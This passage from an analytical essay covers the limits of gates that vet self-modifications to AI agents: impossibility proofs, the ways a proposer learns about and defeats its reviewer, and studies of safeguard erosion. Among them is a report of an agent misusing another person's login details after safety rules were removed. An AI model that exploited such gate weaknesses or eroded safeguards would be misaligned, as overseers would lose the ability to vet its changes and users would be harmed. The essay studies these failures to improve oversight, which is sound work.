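3. If V accepts q, then q prints 0 and scores no better than p. V has accepted a non-improvement, so it isn't sound.
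4. If V rejects q, then q prints 1 and scores better than p. V has rejected an improvement, so it isn't complete.

V has to give one verdict or the other, so no such gate can exist.

Step 2 requires q to refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. The proof also assumes that V always halts, as any gate must if a shop is to use it. If V ran forever on q, then q would wait forever for the verdict and score 0, and there would be no contradiction.

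The argument applies to any score that depends only on what a program does and ranks at least one behavior above another. A corresponding line in the shop's file, which nobody is likely to write by accident, might read: "If the gate accepted this line, charge again after a timeout. If the gate rejected it, wait for the order's status and tell the customer why."

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their proof tools are classical and that the first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Rice's theorem says that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) had already applied the theorem to self-improvement, citing it as an obstacle to testing redesigned code.

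The newer paper adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, and a second theorem about an apparently easier task. In this task, the gate can read the proposer's code and only has to return one improvement if the list of proposals contains any. A proposer can defeat it by listing one unusual candidate followed by copies of the current program. The unusual candidate works out which proposal the gate will return, then prints 0 if it is that proposal and 1 otherwise.

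### Random, hidden and stateful gates

A language model can give different verdicts on the same draft, so a real gate may behave randomly. Every gate that flips coins and always halts is wrong more than a third of the time on some pair of programs. To see why, suppose such a gate had at most a one-in-three chance of being wrong on every pair. Because it always halts, it can use only finitely many sequences of coin flips on each pair. A deterministic program could try them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if that probability is at least one half. This program would always be right, which the first theorem rules out.

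Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to deliberately build a candidate that defeats the gate, but such a candidate still exists. Hiding the code also becomes less effective over time, because a proposer can learn to predict the gate's verdicts from past ones. Giving the gate a memory of earlier decisions doesn't solve the problem either. At any given moment the contents of that memory are fixed, so the gate is an ordinary program that some candidate defeats.

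The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because such a gate isn't purely a program. They therefore don't rule out that human review could help, but they don't show that people judge changes correctly.

### Proposer, reviewer and orchestrator as one program

An appendix extends the result to a team of a proposer, a reviewer and an orchestrator that passes messages, runs tests and applies updates. A single program can simulate all three and their messages, so the whole team has a score just as one agent does. Suppose the team considers replacing its proposer, and that some proposers would make the team succeed and others would make it fail. A candidate proposer can defeat the gate by calculating the gate's decision on itself, then acting like a bad proposer if the gate accepts it and like a good one if the gate rejects it.

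Dividing the rights among several instances therefore doesn't avoid the theorem, but it can limit what the proposer learns about the gate. Moser and colleagues name three channels through which the proposer can learn: questioning the reviewer directly, observing which earlier drafts passed, and reading the reviewer's comments and scores. PROCTOR leaves the third channel open when its Optimizer revises a draft in response to the Teacher's objections.

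According to the appendix, the construction fails if the proposer has none of these channels and no other way to model the reviewer. This seems to conflict with the point about hidden gates, where a candidate that defeats the gate exists whether or not anyone can find it. Both can be true if isolation only stops the proposer from deliberately exploiting the gate's mistakes, in which case a bad draft could still get through by chance.

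### What bounded testing recovers

The impossibility disappears if the gate only has to evaluate candidates using tests it can finish. Let J_T be a bounded score that counts a program as successful only if it prints 1 within T steps. The gate also limits the number of proposals and the time allowed for generating each one. It can then run every candidate and return the first one with a higher bounded score than the current program, or report that there is none. This procedure always halts, never returns a candidate that fails to improve the bounded score, and finds an improvement whenever the proposals include one and all arrive in time.

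The self-referring candidate no longer works, because it has to run the gate. The gate runs candidates for up to T steps each, so running it takes more than T steps. The candidate can't finish in time and scores 0. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids Rice's theorem in a similar way, by considering only behavior within a fixed time limit.

For agents that interact with an environment, Moser and colleagues recover the guarantee only under three further conditions: runs have a fixed length, the possible actions and observations are finite in number, and the gate can calculate the exact probability of each response. A shop doesn't know the probability that its payment service will complete a charge after a timeout, so it has to estimate scores from a sample of cases. Its gate can therefore be wrong by chance, even about the bounded score.

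### How accepted changes can add up to a loss

The recovered guarantee covers only the bounded score, which can rise while true performance falls. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which this happens at every step. Suppose the shop tests six kinds of refund and allows one minute for each. The original agent gets all six right but takes two minutes over each one. Every patch makes one kind of refund fast and another kind wrong:

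| Version | Right within a minute | Right but late | Wrong | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After patch 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After patch 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After patch 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A perfect gate for the bounded score accepts all three patches. If the suite also had fourteen easy refunds that every version got right in time, the test score would rise from 14 to 17 out of 20 while the true score fell from 20 to 17. No patch tricks the gate or refers to itself. The loss occurs after the one-minute limit, and a single test with a three-minute limit would reveal it.

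Losses can build up outside the tests in other ways. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) studies prompts in which several rules guard against the same harm. Suppose the shop's file has one rule to wait after a timeout and another never to charge an order that the payment record shows as paid. Deleting either rule saves time and causes no double charges in testing, because the other rule still prevents them. The gate therefore measures a small improvement and accepts the deletion.

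In one series of edits, a gate that checked every batch for harm accepted three deletions of this kind. The agent then misused another person's login details in 2.5% of runs, below the researchers' limit of 5%, but a weaker model given the same prompt did so in 57.5%. Larger tests could make a gate less safe, because they were better at detecting the real gain from removing a safeguard. When a safeguard lowered the agent's success rate by 15 percentage points, a gate using a statistical test kept all six systems protected when it tested on 20 tasks, but none when it tested on 40. In most of these experiments the researchers proposed the deletions themselves, so the results don't show how often ordinary optimizers would do this.

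*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) reports that performance declined as rules accumulated, although each rule had passed its own check.

Luck is another source of drift. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, analyse a case in which every proposal does the same amount of harm but noise lets some of them pass:

expected loss per round = harm of a proposal × chance that one passes

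If every proposal lowers accuracy by 2 points and the gate accepts one in a quarter of the rounds, the system loses 0.5 points per round on average, or 10 points over 20 rounds. This happens even if every round uses new test cases, and each accepted change still appears to be a gain.

In another experiment, a small Qwen model rewrote instructions that were already good. With 16 test items, the system reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks, while accuracy on separate items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 test items, it reported gains of 5.4 and 3.3 points, and accuracy on the separate items rose by 4.3 and 1.8 points.

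### What this means for ordinary prompt edits

The theorem shows that every gate fails on some input, but it gives no failure rate. A gate could be wrong about a strange self-referring program and right about every draft a shop will ever see. If the shop holds everything constant except one patch of at most 500 characters, there are only finitely many possible patches, so a list of correct verdicts would in principle be a perfect gate. The theorem doesn't rule out such a list, but nobody knows the correct verdicts, which is the ordinary problem of testing.

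Only experiments can show how often a gate fails. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) tested small models that kept any prompt edit that scored higher on the same 40 problems each time. Even when a real improvement was available, 30% to 42% of the accepted edits brought no gain on separate problems, and 10% to 33% did harm. When no large improvement was available, the weakest model lost 4.9 points. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss in early runs, but it did not recur in their pre-registered study.

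False acceptances don't always lower the final result much. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a model spend 200 rounds modifying a program that classifies forest types. With 2,000 test cases, a gate that kept the best-scoring change wrongly accepted 75 changes in 30 runs, nearly a fifth of all the changes it accepted. The final program still improved by 7.04 points, compared with 7.02 for a strict gate that made no false acceptances.

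A designer can also choose whether to risk accepting bad changes or rejecting good ones. A gate that demanded a formal proof that each change is an improvement would accept only real improvements, but Moser and colleagues show that it would miss infinitely many of them. A shop also couldn't supply such a proof for a rule that depends on an outside payment service. Statistical gates likewise risk missing improvements when they reject doubtful changes, and the one in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) may go on rejecting them indefinitely. AGORA, a framework for teams that revise themselves, is more lenient. Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026) describe it in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, and it undoes a change only if the team does clearly worse on 20 problems.

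It isn't clear how much improvement a strict gate prevents. In Hu and Tang's study, none of the stricter rules reliably beat keeping whatever scored higher, and using one standard significance test reduced the gain by 7.4 and 12.3 points in two settings. But *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that a gate requiring statistically reliable gains achieved the highest final score in all 20 of its settings. Proposed changes help more often in some systems than in others, so a threshold that suits one system may be too strict for another.

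### Limiting proposals, stating test bounds and using fresh tests

Moser and colleagues recommend allowing only a finite number of proposals and restricting the kinds of update. Applying this to shared instructions is a simple inference. If patches can only change the dollar limit in the refund rule to a whole number from 0 to 100, the shop can test all 101 versions. So and colleagues tested a different restriction, which stopped the proposer from editing a crucial safeguard. In one experiment, all six systems stayed protected, but task success was 5 percentage points lower.

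Limiting what the proposer learns about the gate is also consistent with the appendix, but the proposer can learn something even from accept-or-reject verdicts alone. Ten verdicts can form 1,024 different sequences, and the proposer can adapt its next draft to the sequence it sees. REUSE, the strict gate that Sun and colleagues designed, returns only verdicts and divides its permitted chance of error among all the possible sequences.

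This protection requires a lot of data. With one draft per round, a permitted error of 5%, and half of each share used for the acceptance test, REUSE's formula requires the first patch to fix at least eight test cases if it breaks none. By the tenth round, after two accepted patches, the next one would have to fix 21. In the earlier PROCTOR example, the shop's agent failed only eight of its 32 training cases, so REUSE would soon stop accepting patches.

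Moser and colleagues advise making the limits of testing explicit. Though they don't specify such a record, a shop could list the test cases, the time limit and the model alongside each accepted rule. If it switched to a cheaper model, it would then know that its old results no longer apply, and So and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests after any such switch.

To address drift, Moser and colleagues propose retesting periodically with a larger time limit. They don't call for new test cases, but the need for them can be inferred from their result, since a missing case can hide a loss just as a time limit can. Shawn points out that new test cases for every round would make the comparisons valid again, but that agents rarely have enough labelled data. In the one setting where Hu and Tang drew new cases each round, the final gain did not increase.

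An occasional audit takes fewer evaluations. Hu and Tang scored the original and current instructions on 64 items not used to choose between versions. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the system had used to test candidates, and removed the average bias from the reported gain. Comparing the current version with the original would also expose a series of losses too small to notice one at a time. Single estimates were still off by about 6 points, so an audit of this size would miss many small declines. If the shop used the results to choose its next patches, it would also need new cases for each audit.
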